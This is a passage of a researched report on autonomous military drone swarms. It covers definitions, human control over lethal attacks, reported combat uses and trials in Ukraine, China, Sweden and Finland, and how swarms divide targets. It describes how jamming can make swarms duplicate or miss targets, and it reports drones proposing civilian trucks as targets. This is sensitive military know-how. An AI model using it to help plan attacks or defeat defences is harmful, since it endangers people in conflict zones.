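# Autonomous swarms in military operations: command, reorganisation and tactics humans do not foresee

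## What a swarm is, and the terms of command

A military swarm is a group of machines that share information and divide tasks among themselves without a person directing each one. Most are small flying drones, but ground vehicles, boats and submarines can also form swarms, and one swarm can mix several kinds. People still give the group its purpose, such as searching a valley or destroying the radars in an area. The machines then work out which of them goes where, and do so again when one is lost or the situation changes.

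Horse archers were already swarming in the fourth century, converging on an enemy from several sides at once, according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Researchers at MIT flew small groups of drones in 2006, but each experiment took weeks to plan and a computer on the ground fed the drones their data, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. In 2020, *Swarm Robotics* reported that no military swarm was operational. Ukrainian forces have since begun to send out small groups of armed drones that work out among themselves which attacks first, and when, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*.

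Two practical problems drive interest in swarms. If every drone needs its own pilot, the supply of pilots limits the number of drones. And a drone that depends on a radio link to its pilot is of little use once the enemy cuts the link. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop coordination software, argue in *NATO Drones* that coordination addresses both problems, because one operator can supervise several drones that keep navigating and dividing up work when satellite navigation or communications fail.

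### What counts as a swarm

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no agreed definition of a swarm and proposed a working one: several robots that "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". Coordination is a better guide than numbers, since some experts would accept two machines and others want at least forty. Zak Kallenborn, a George Mason University researcher quoted in Defence and Security, requires only that the machines communicate and make collective decisions with some degree of AI and autonomy.

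Several other things look like swarms from the ground. A salvo is many weapons launched together that do not coordinate after launch. A drone light show can be far larger than any military swarm without any coordination between the drones. An external computer commanded all 1,218 drones that Intel flew at the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the drones made none of the decisions themselves.

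A group of individually piloted drones is not a swarm either, even when each has sophisticated software on board. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 remotely piloted quadcopters in an operation it called Spiderweb. If the signal failed, onboard software that its developers had trained on pictures of bombers took over and steered the drone toward a weak point. Each drone could do this without any information about what the others were doing, yet Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* treats the ability as the threshold at which a swarm becomes more than a mass launch.

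Whether a crewed aircraft's drone escorts count as a swarm depends on how the pilot commands them. If the pilot gives one order to all the escorts and they divide the work among themselves, they are a swarm and the pilot is its commander. If the pilot gives each escort its own orders, the aircraft are a small formation with a human leader. Some specialists would call the whole arrangement "teaming", in which each member knows the plan and its own role, like a basketball team. Others told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that distinguishing teaming from swarming causes more confusion than it removes.

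### Three test cases

Suppose an attacker launches hundreds of Shahed-type drones at one city. The Shahed-136 is an Iranian one-way attack drone that costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 and carries a 40 to 50 kilogram warhead. Its crew loads the route before launch as a list of positions and altitudes, and the drone generally receives no updates afterwards. Scientific American explains that the more than 100 drones Iran sent towards Israel in June 2025 could not change course in response to events. If the defenders shoot down every drone bound for a power station, none of the others turns towards it. Such an attack is a salvo, whatever its size, although Scientific American uses the phrase "rudimentary swarm". *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) notes that people also often call Russia's mass attacks "drone swarms". Some of Russia's Shaheds reportedly carry communications equipment.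 A link to an operator would make those drones remotely controlled, but they would become a swarm only if they passed information to one another and used it to reassign targets among themselves.

Three drones that decide among themselves which strikes first are a swarm, though a person may well have chosen the target. They exchange information and arrive at an order of attack that nobody set for them. Serhii Kupriienko, chief executive of the Ukrainian-founded software company Swarmer, told an interviewer that when one drone in such a group fails, the others adjust at once by approaching from another angle or taking over its job. A rough test of whether a group is a swarm, then, is to remove one member and see whether the rest behave differently.

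The hardest case is five drones, each locked on to a point that a person chose. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg watched a trial of this kind on a farm in Maryland, which InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) retells in Ukrainian. Five quadcopters from the company Auterion took off and formed a V. The operator picked out five patches of pixels on a hand-held screen showing an old British tank, then lifted a safety cover and pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres on their own, each fixed on its patch, and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They hit its side one after another with chalk charges. The defence publisher Janes describes the same feature, called Pixel Lock, in an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025.

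The drones in Maryland flew in formation, so they coordinated their movement, but the person had already done most of the work of dividing up the attack. The software may have matched drones to points or set their order of arrival, but the group divided nothing else itself. The drones can fairly be called a swarm in flight and something close to five guided missiles in the attack. The case also shows that autonomy and swarming are separate properties, because each drone steered itself in the final seconds, when the group had the least left to divide.

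### Wider and narrower definitions

Makers and officials define swarms very differently, often for good reasons. The British aviation regulator has to protect spectators from falling drones, and how the drones coordinate hardly matters for that purpose. CAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Rotary Wing Swarm Operations* (2022) therefore counts any two or more aircraft "controlled collectively rather than individually", including those that follow preset waypoints. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), from the audit office of the US Congress, sets the minimum at three drones and also includes those on preset flight paths. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) defines swarms simply as large groups of drones working together.

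NATO had no agreed definition of a swarm when its air power research centre, JAPCC, published *Defining the Swarm* (2022), which explains why. Developers care about how the machines achieve autonomy, while commanders who want to use a swarm care about what it can do and how much human involvement it needs. Someone under attack can see none of this. JAPCC proposed a definition based on appearances: multiple entities in formation that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective, however they achieve it. It advised treating any group that seems to act together as a swarm until proved otherwise. This approach is sensible for an air-defence crew but less useful to anyone asking about command, because the definition deliberately leaves out who or what directs the swarm.

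Companies also use "swarm" broadly. Auterion (2026) announced a "combat drone swarm" strike in Florida in which one operator commanded three drones against three targets. RUSI's commentary uses a more modest term, "single operator, multi-platform" operation, for most current technology and treats collective intelligence as a separate, later stage.

Kupriienko uses a narrow definition, in which every member must know everything about every other, with no leader and no single point of failure. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, are stricter and exclude light shows, groups that follow a leader drone, and a hundred drones under one operator. They imagine two forces of 500 drones. Blue's drones fly scripted formations under one human operator, and each picks a nearby enemy. Red's drones share a common picture of the battle over short-range links and assign themselves to targets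 one to one. Red avoids Blue's wasted shots and dependence on a central controller, and it keeps working when it loses contact with headquarters. As of August 2025, Bates and Quick had found no true swarm anywhere by this standard.

Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of software they want the Pentagon to ask for, so a narrow definition suits her business, much as a wide one suits Auterion's. The contrast between Red and Blue is still real. In China, the state electronics group CETC also defines a swarm by more than the number of drones. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, cites its description of a swarm as a combat system "driven by collective emergence". The phrase refers to emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions among the members of a group and is not programmed into any of them.

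The definition used here, given in the opening sentence, falls between these camps. It excludes groups that follow preset routes, because they don't divide tasks after launch. It includes a group in which a leader drone assigns the tasks in flight, which Bates and Quick would not call a swarm. A group that gets its tasks from a computer on the ground is a borderline case, because the tasks are no longer shared out if the link to the computer is lost.

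The choice of definition affects how one reads any claim about use in war. RUSI's commentary says that swarms have not fought on any meaningful scale in Ukraine, while *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls them a battlefield staple there. Much of that disagreement is probably about what "swarm" means. Fink and Westlake's figure of more than 100,000 combat missions counts missions that Swarmer's software supported, some of which may not have been swarm missions.

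### In, on and off the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system senses something, decides what to do and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human off the loop, the system can attack without approval and nobody is watching to stop it.

These labels are more accurate when applied separately to navigation, choice of target and attack, though people often apply them to a whole machine. In the Maryland trial, software did the final flying, while a person chose the aim points and released the drones. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that chose the target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Fink and Westlake describe software that works out which drone is best placed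 to continue the mission, while the operator confirms the target and decides whether to strike.

Officials do not always use the labels consistently. The Pentagon runs a series of swarm trials called Swarm Forge, and a defence official told Bloomberg that humans there are "on" the loop, because the drones can find and attack a target autonomously. Yet the same official said a human commander confirms the choice of target, which puts a human "in" the loop for the decision to attack. This confirmation mattered in the June 2026 round, when commanders rejected civilian pickup trucks that some of the drones had proposed as targets.

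A person on the loop is useful only if they can intervene in time. Kupriienko says an operator can intervene when a single drone goes wrong, but with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". In his example, the human decision comes earlier, when a commander sends ten drones into a marked area to find and strike tanks. Whoever assigns the task is responsible for making sure that no civilians are there.

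"Autonomous weapon" usually means a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The term overlaps only partly with "swarm", because a single drone can be an autonomous weapon and a swarm that carries only cameras is not one.

### Command, jamming and learning

Command and control means the authority, people and systems a commander uses to direct forces. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli associate command with deciding on the mission, and control with passing on orders, watching the results and reporting back. People still decide on a swarm's objective, the weapons it carries and the conditions for using it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that after launch the swarm arguably exercises tactical control over its own members, directing their local movements in detail as a junior leader otherwise would.

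Armies already have a way of leading people they cannot supervise minute by minute. Under mission command, a superior gives subordinates a purpose and limits and lets them decide how to achieve it. An officer might order a platoon to keep the enemy off a bridge until dawn without firing into the village, and let it decide where to dig in. An order to a swarm looks similar, but a lieutenant knows why the bridge matters and can query an order that no longer makes sense, whereas software contains only as much of the purpose as its designers and operators managed to put into it.

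Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies an enemy uses, so that receivers can no longer pick out the signal. It can cut off a pilot's video and commands, or deprive a drone of satellite navigation. This is a large part of why designers move decisions on board the drone. But the radio links between a swarm's members can also be jammed, and a swarm that loses them may become just a set of separate drones.

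Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it try actions and adjusting it towards those that earn a higher score. A designer might award points in a simulator for each target a group of drones finds, subtract points for collisions, and run the exercise many thousands of times. The designer writes the scoring rule but doesn't specify the method, so the drones may learn a manoeuvre that no instructor taught, and the software may provide no explanation of why the manoeuvre works.

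This raises two questions. The first is who directs a self-directing group when the commander sets its task but cannot follow, and perhaps cannot stop, what each member does. The second is whether a commander should use a good plan that nobody understands. Refusing it may mean losing a chance to win, but accepting it means trusting a scoring rule that somebody else wrote.

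## What swarms have done in combat and trials

The urgency of these questions depends on how much swarms decide in practice. The swarms known to have fought are small, usually three drones, and people still choose their targets, or at least the area where the drones search for one. Groups of around a hundred or more have flown only in demonstrations, and most public information about these demonstrations comes from the people who staged them.

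### Swarmer's missions in Ukraine

The best available evidence of swarms in combat comes from The Wall Street Journal (2025), which reported on 2 September that Ukrainian forces had been attacking with them for much of the previous year. Its sources were a senior Ukrainian officer and Swarmer, the software company that Kupriienko runs.

Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces the officer's description of a common mission against a Russian trench. One reconnaissance drone flies with two others that carry small bombs. An operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage when they spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones then decide among themselves which one will release its bombs and when.

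The newspaper's description is unclear about whether the operator gives the command to engage at the start or after the drones find a target. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, the operator authorises the attack once the drones have identified a target, which would put a person in the loop. But if the operator gives the command at the start, along with the search zone, the three drones find and bomb a trench without further human action and are an autonomous weapon.

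The officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones, and that others had used as many as eight. Kupriienko said tests had used up to 25. The first missions, about a year earlier, laid mines. The officer is anonymous, but his account is probably close to the truth because he isn't selling the software and his numbers are modest.

Fink, who runs Swarmer's American side, told investors on 13 May 2026 how its missions had changed since April 2024. MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026) carries the transcript. In many early missions, the software flew the drones to the target area, a pilot took over to fire, and the software flew them home. In later ones, reconnaissance drones sent back video and the operator marked the target on a screen. The software then flew the attack drones and assigned each target to the drone with the best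 chance of hitting it. Fink said this assignment "was not a decision for the operator to make", since better information was available near the target. He said most current missions work this way and that the groups had grown from three drones to between eight and ten.

Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) reports that the drones still need a crew of three (a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator), down from nine. A typical mission uses three drones, so the ratio is one person per drone.

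### What the mission counts include

Swarmer itself reports use on a far larger scale. Kupriienko told Defense One in September 2025 that front-line troops had used the software in more than 70,000 operations. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, written after the Wall Street Journal's story, gives more than 10,000 missions, which may be an older count. By February 2026 Swarmer claimed more than 100,000, and it gave the same figure in its third-quarter results, published on 10 November (Swarmer, 2026).

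These figures count missions flown with Swarmer's software, not swarm attacks. The company profile on MarketBeat's page says the drones carried Swarmer's operating system, "operating at varying degrees of autonomy" according to what each user wanted, so a reconnaissance flight under a pilot's control could qualify. Fink told investors that the company's base product handles functions such as encryption, messages between drones and video streaming, but "does not include any autonomy", which customers get only with the full version. The profile and Fink use different names for the operating system, so they may not mean exactly the same product, but neither description limits the count to missions in which drones shared out the work.

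A rough calculation supports this. Fink attributed the 100,000 missions to nearly 50 military units, an average of about 2,000 each. The officer who spoke to the Wall Street Journal had counted more than a hundred in his own unit, about a twentieth of that average. His count covers a shorter period and his unit may have been a light user, but a gap this wide suggests that most of the 100,000 were not the kind of mission he described. The number of genuine swarm missions could plausibly be in the thousands, but nobody has published a figure.

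Future counts of drones carrying Swarmer's software may be an even poorer guide to how many can swarm. In May 2026 Swarmer announced a $2.86 million contract with the Ukrainian drone maker Meta Bureau. An analyst on the call put the number of licences at 16,000. Meta Bureau will install the full software on some of its drones, but many will get only the base product, which does not enable swarming. The contract includes an option to pay up to $10.4 million more for upgrades.

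It is unclear whether use has grown since February. "More than 100,000" could include substantial growth, but Swarmer's revenue fell to about $20,000 in the first quarter of 2026 from about $111,000 a year earlier. The company attributed the fall mainly to the end of work for what had been its largest Ukrainian customer. Revenue is a poor measure of how much customers fly, because the company books much of it when they activate their licences.

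### Doubts in the Ukrainian forces

Ukrainian officials are more cautious than Swarmer. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told the news agency AFP in 2026 that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase". In the same article, published by Kyiv Post as *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, the deputy commander-in-chief, Andrii Lebedenko, called Ukraine's swarm projects small but growing and said mass deployment was possible "in the coming years". An officer of the 412th brigade said the military had been waiting for swarms for a very long time and the only question was when they would come.

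Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes autonomy software for drones, told AFP that swarms were "totally overhyped". He compared the focus on them to obsessing over the italics button in Microsoft Word instead of the whole program. He has a competing product to promote, but the combat record so far gives his view some support. Swarmer's drones took over navigation, the attack run and the sharing of targets, and a drone flying alone can use the first two.

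Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, said on 15 July 2026 that "swarming software exists, but it is not combat proven yet" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*). He was speaking mainly about Russia and may not have meant to include Ukraine's own software. He also defined swarming strictly, as AI coordinating several drones to strike a target without any operator involvement. A mission in which an operator marks the target on a screen does not meet that definition, no matter how the drones then divide the work. His statement is therefore compatible with the officer's hundred missions. Small groups of drones have fought with a person choosing the target or the search area, but neither Pavlenko nor Swarmer describes dozens of drones fighting without a person making that choice.

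Pavlenko said Russian forces struggle to attack an area at long range with more than ten piloted drones at once. They launch hundreds together, but after 200 kilometres the drones reach the target area at different times, which gives the defenders time to react. Drones that shared their positions could adjust their speeds to arrive together, so the staggered arrival suggests that these drones don't coordinate. Some other munitions in these attacks carry radios that form a mesh network, in which each one can relay signals for the others, but Pavlenko still distinguished such attacks from swarms.

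People still choose the targets partly because drones have trouble recognising them. Ukrainian units described the problem in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025). A pilot in the 110th brigade called AI targeting "still raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with vehicles on rough ground. Heorhii Volkov, a drone commander in the Khartiia brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake puddles for vehicles. In one attack his team switched it on only after the first hit, and he found it most useful when a target was already burning. The software has probably improved since, but if a group of drones chooses its own targets, one that mistakes a puddle for a truck can send its neighbours to the puddle too.

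Euromaidan Press also mentions six Russian attack drones that flew as a group and had distinctive wing markings, powerful onboard computers and mobile-phone modems. It suggests they may have been testing swarm coordination, though flying together is weak evidence of that.

There is better evidence that Russia lets single drones choose targets. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this and other drones and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI make the final choice of target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of New York Times reporting. Ukraine has an interest in the finding, but the finding is based on physical evidence. That evidence is better for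 establishing what software a drone carried than what the software decided on its last flight.

### The test near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist described, in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, a test that had taken place about two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who spoke at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy.

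In Kokhanovskyy's account, Ukrainian forces switched ten quadcopters to "Terminator Mode" and sent them to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in eastern Ukraine. The drones were to search an area and attack whatever they found. They had no link to an operator, so nobody could watch through their cameras or stop them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats his statement that "Everything it sees will be killed." Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The test was a one-off. Kokhanovskyy was not present, and there is no recording of the attack.

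The account does establish that a named industry figure was willing to say publicly that Ukraine had released such weapons against people. This gives it some credibility, since Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous final attacks on people and the admission could embarrass his government. But he also has reasons to tell the story. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that he wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step.

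The evidence does not establish that the ten drones killed anyone. The pilots who flew over later saw the result but had to infer the cause, and artillery, mines and ordinary piloted drones were also killing soldiers and destroying trucks on that front. Footage of the same ground just before the test would help, as would fragments of the drones' explosives, but neither has appeared. No one has said how many of the ten drones found a target, or how they would have treated a wounded soldier or a civilian. Two soldiers and a truck would account for only three of the drones, unless several struck the same target.

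Later versions sound firmer than the original. Small Wars Journal reports two dead Russian soldiers where the original said "a couple", and says the manufacturer "confirmed" the killings, although it adds "if true" further down. Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that people have died at the sole discretion of an AI. That may be right, but both articles rely on the same interview and add no new evidence.

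There is also no sign that the drones were a swarm, since none of these accounts describes them exchanging information or dividing up the area. If they did neither, the attack was a salvo of autonomous weapons. The case with the least human involvement may therefore have involved no coordination, while people keep more control over the decision in Swarmer's missions, where the drones do coordinate.

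One academic New Scientist consulted concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better. Ukraine seems not to have repeated the test, but the legal ban would explain that equally well.

The account also shows how incomplete the public record may be. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study by the American think tank CSIS, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It concluded that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield and that swarming was limited to small experiments. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the people CSIS interviewed either did not know about the test or did not mention it.

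### Chinese demonstrations

The largest numbers come from China. On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by the military's National University of Defence Technology. According to the broadcast, as relayed in Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), one soldier can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles. The drones scout, jam, act as decoys or attack, and each can switch roles. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, said that the drones divide the work by "autonomous negotiation" and that researchers had tested an algorithm that lets the drones plan their own routes and keep searching an area under jamming. The drones learned in simulators and in real flights.

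The broadcast's central claim is about what one soldier *can* control. The footage showed researchers watching the status of multiple drones on a screen, but not how many flew or how often the researchers stepped in. CCTV gave no failure rate, and no outside observer has described the test. Size alone is also not much of an advance. *What Is A 'Jellyfish' Drone Swarm* (Butson, 2026) describes a 2016 test of the US Defense Department's Perdix programme in which fighter jets released 103 tiny drones that organised themselves in the air. The newer part of the Chinese claim is that drones with different jobs divided the work among themselves under jamming, and television footage is least able to prove that part.

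CETC, the Chinese state electronics group, gave a second demonstration in March. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports CETC's claim that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. CETC's engineers also told state television that the drones operate without human control and can complete the mission together "even with zero signal". A person can't control drones without a signal, so the one-person figure must refer to giving the swarm its task, or to times when the link works. Hosford thinks similar claims from China's civilian drone industry make CETC's more credible. They do make it more plausible that Chinese engineers have the components, but companies seeking military contracts have the same incentive to exaggerate as CETC.

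Neither demonstration shows that ordinary Chinese combat units have swarms. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), writing for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, find that drone warfare has become part of the armed forces' annual training requirements. They cite a navy exercise, broadcast on 4 January, in which a unit playing the enemy sent waves of low-flying attack drones at ships so that the crews could practise shooting them down. Those drones could have been a salvo rather than a swarm, and the only swarm they describe is the one in the university's test. Routine training with attack drones would make it easier to introduce swarms later, but it doesn't show that ordinary units already have them.

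### Iran, Sweden and Finland

One report of a swarm from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran is too weak to count as a case of swarming in combat. After Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E fighter, its pilot reportedly described a vast number of drones moving together in the shape of a jellyfish, with larger aircraft in the middle and smaller ones beneath them like tentacles. Butson, who retells the story second-hand, notes that the pilot had suffered a concussion while ejecting and that intelligence officials disagree about what the pilot saw. Even an accurate sighting would not show that the drones were coordinating themselves, since drones on preset routes can also fly in formation.

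The Swedish test that made news in September 2026 has much better evidence behind it, but it involved a single drone. It took place in January on a snow-covered range, using a BAE Systems drone called ALMA with software from the Swedish company Scaleout. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) ("Without human intervention"), which summarises Amir's article, the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's limits and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout and never took over.

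This is good evidence that software on a small drone can rank targets and attack one within limits set by people, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a forest full of decoys with no pilot on standby. BAE's press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike. The ability isn't entirely new, since Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters by itself. Harpy can follow a radar's signal, though, whereas the Swedish drone had no signal to follow and had to pick out a vehicle by its appearance.

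Sweden has a separate swarm project that is easy to confuse with this test. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a January 2025 video in which ten quadcopters take off together and send pictures of snowy forest to operators on the ground.

The most recent trial took place in Finland on 2 December 2026, when the defence company Patria and the AI laboratory NestAI showed their SWARMR system at a closed event. Nexithon Technologies' *Patria's SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (2026) describes scout and strike drones that form one network under a single operator, who approves every attack. The drones navigate by camera when jamming blocks satellite signals, and keep coordinating if the link to the ground fails. If the approval rule holds, an enemy who jams that link can stop the swarm from attacking, though not from searching, and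 the operator's side will be tempted to relax the rule. As with Auterion's three-drone strike in Florida, public information about how the system performed comes mainly from its makers.

### The cases by size, decisions and evidence

The table runs from the largest group to the smallest, with groups of unknown size at the end.

| Case | Drones | What the machines decided | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
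| Chinese university test, January 2026 | More than 200 claimed | Who scouts, jams, decoys or attacks; routes under jamming | Weak: state television, relayed by Rediff |
| US Perdix test, 2016 | 103 | How to organise themselves in the air | Fair: official test, retold by Butson |
| CETC demonstration, March 2026 | 96 claimed | How to continue together without a signal | Weak: maker's claim on state television, relayed by Hosford |
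| Chasiv Yar test, about 2024 | 10 | What to attack; no sign of coordination | Weak: one named source, not present, no recording |
| Swedish swarm video, January 2025 | 10 | Unclear; the drones sent back video | Fair for the flight, weak for autonomy: demonstration video |
| Swarmer in combat, since 2024 | Usually 3, up to 10 | Which drone attacks, and when | Fairly good: an officer and the company, in The Wall Street Journal and MarketBeat |
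| Russian formation, 2025 | 6 | Unknown | Weak: sighting reported by Euromaidan Press |
| Swedish ALMA test, January 2026 | 1 | Which target to attack, within human limits | Fairly good: detailed press account, pilot on standby |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | 1 | The final target, according to Ukraine | Fair: wreckage, examined by one side in the war |
| Finnish SWARMR trial, December 2026 | Not published | How to coordinate; a person approves attacks | Weak: closed event, described by Nexithon Technologies |
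| "Jellyfish" over Iran, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Very weak: second-hand account from a concussed pilot |

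## How the drones in a swarm coordinate

Drones that divide up work need a way to decide which drone does what. Paul Scharre, a former US Army infantryman who studies military robotics, described four ways of doing this in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015). From most to least centralised, they are centralised control, hierarchical control, coordination by consensus and emergent coordination. They differ in how much the drones have to communicate with one another, and therefore in how jamming affects them.

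### Central planners and squad leaders

Under centralised control, every drone reports its position and what it has detected to a single planner, which sends each drone its own task. Only the planner has information from the whole group; the other drones need only their own tasks. The planner can be a drone in the group or a computer on the ground, though a group directed by a ground computer is only a borderline swarm.

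Losing an ordinary drone does little harm, because the planner detects that its reports have stopped and gives the task to another drone, but losing the planner stops all new tasking at once. Each drone then does whatever its designers programmed it to do, such as finishing its last order or flying home. A jammer can have the same effect without destroying anything. However, a planner with all the information can compare complete plans, and Scharre thinks it may reach a good enough answer faster than a decentralised group, which may need several attempts. He also warns that detailed central plans can be brittle when the battlefield changes quickly, even if the radio links are excellent.

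Hierarchical control puts squad leaders between the planner and the other drones. Each drone reports to its squad leader, which keeps detailed information on the squad and sends the planner only a summary. The planner gives the squad a task, such as searching the east bank of a river, and the leader divides it among the members. If a leader crashes, its squad is left without instructions while the other squads carry on. If only the link between leader and planner fails, the squad can continue with its last task. Designers can let a squad replace a lost leader, but the surviving members have to agree among themselves which of them takes over.

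### Assigning targets by auction

In the consensus model, no drone is in charge, and the drones exchange messages until they agree. They can vote, but an auction is better suited to sharing out targets. Each drone calculates how much of a resource, such as flight time, it would use on a target and broadcasts that figure as its bid. The drone with the lowest bid takes the target.

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, showed how drones can divide tasks by auction without an auctioneer. Each drone keeps a list of the best bid it has heard for every target and passes the list to its neighbours. When it learns that another drone has beaten its bid, it withdraws and bids for another target.

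Suppose drones A, B and C have found a radar, a missile launcher and a truck. Each drone can attack one target, and the flight times in minutes are:

| | Radar | Launcher | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Drone C | 4 | 6 | 7 |

All three drones bid for the radar first, because it is the nearest target for each of them. A wins because it is 2 minutes away. B and C then bid for the launcher, which is closer to each of them than the truck, and C wins, at 6 minutes to B's 7. B takes the truck, 8 minutes away. Each drone now has its own target, and the total flight time is 16 minutes.

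A central planner with the same table would cut the total to 13 minutes by sending A to the launcher, B to the radar and C to the truck. A and C would each fly a minute longer, but B would save five. The simple auction misses this plan because A keeps the target it has already won. More complex auctions can find such swaps, but they take more rounds of messages. *CC-OPI* (2026), a paper on assigning tasks within drone swarms, describes auction methods in general as near-optimal, so a gap this large may not be typical.

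Now suppose that B flies between the other two and relays their messages, and that a jammer cuts the link between B and C before the bidding starts. C receives no bids and takes the radar, and A takes it too. B receives bids only from A, so it takes the launcher, which it can reach a minute sooner than the truck. Two drones are flying to the radar and none to the truck, although all three have followed their program.

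With a direct link between A and C, A could have passed on the bids, and the cut would only have caused a delay. The failure occurs when lost links split the group into parts that cannot reach each other. *CC-OPI* describes the same failure in larger swarms, where isolated groups take on the same task because their information is out of date. It also reports that assignment quality drops substantially once communication falls below a certain level. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) cites studies of a widely used auction method in which lost messages left some tasks duplicated and others unassigned. This became more likely as the number of robots and tasks grew.

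No program can remove the problem entirely, because B cannot tell whether C has crashed or only lost its radio. If the remaining drones take over a silent drone's target, the swarm may attack it twice, but if they leave it alone, the swarm may not attack it at all. Attacking twice is a minor mistake against a tank that may need several hits anyway, but a serious one when there are more targets than drones.

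Swarmer's software in Ukraine also gives each target to the drone with the best chance of hitting it. Either an auction or a planner on one of the drones could produce that result, but Kupriienko insists that a swarm has no leader, which suggests something like an auction.

### Flocking rules and digital pheromones

Emergent coordination does without agreement. Each drone reacts to what its neighbours are doing, and the behaviour of the group follows from all these reactions. The standard example comes from computer animation. Craig Reynolds wanted to animate a flock of birds without drawing each bird's path, and in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987) he gave every simulated bird the same three rules, in order of priority:

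1. Avoid colliding with nearby birds.
2. Match their heading and speed.
3. Stay close to them.

The order matters because the rules can conflict. Reynolds first tried averaging the directions given by the rules, which worked in ordinary flight but not in emergencies. On a street grid between skyscrapers, a bird may be safe flying north or east, but if it averages the two it flies north-east into a building. He therefore gave the most urgent rule as much of the bird's limited acceleration as it needed and left the rest for the other rules.

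Restricting each bird to responding to its neighbours matters just as much. In an earlier version, each bird steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and widely scattered birds all converged on that point at once. With this restriction, the flock moved like a real one. It could also split to pass an obstacle, because a bird that still had neighbours did not react when the rest turned away.

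These rules keep a group together but do not give it a task. Reynolds steered his flocks by adding a pull towards a point he could move. Scharre suggests that a person could direct a swarm in a similar way, using simulated pheromones to attract the drones to targets and repel them from threats.

The idea comes from insects such as termites, which coordinate by changing their surroundings instead of communicating directly. Biologists call this stigmergy. Where an insect might leave a scent, a drone puts a number on a digital map. Suppose each drone gives every square it has searched a mark of 8, and the mark halves every five minutes. Other drones steer towards the lowest number nearby. Without any drone planning the search, they spread out to avoid ground that a neighbour has just covered, then begin to return to it after 15 minutes, when the mark has fallen to 1.

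Scharre writes that swarms using such indirect communication are immune to direct jamming of their messages, which is true of drones that watch each other through cameras. Drones that share a map of digital pheromones by radio can still be jammed, but the effect is mild, because a drone with an old map only searches some squares twice.

When an emergent swarm loses a member, the neighbouring drones close the gap. Cohesion fails first. If smoke or darkness hides the drones from one another, the swarm splits into groups that carry on separately. No drone has information about the whole situation, so none can tell that a target has been left uncovered.

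### How many messages a swarm needs

The number of messages limits how large a swarm can grow, because drones that share a radio frequency have to take turns. If each of 100 drones sends its position to every other drone, the total is 100 × 99 = 9,900 messages. If each sends its position to only six neighbours, the total is 600.

The table compares one round of updates under several arrangements. Under centralised and hierarchical control, every drone sends one report up and receives one order back in each round. The hierarchical swarm has squads of ten, each led by one of its members, and a separate planner at the top.

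| Arrangement | Messages, 100 drones | Messages, 200 drones | Sent and received by the busiest station, 100 drones |
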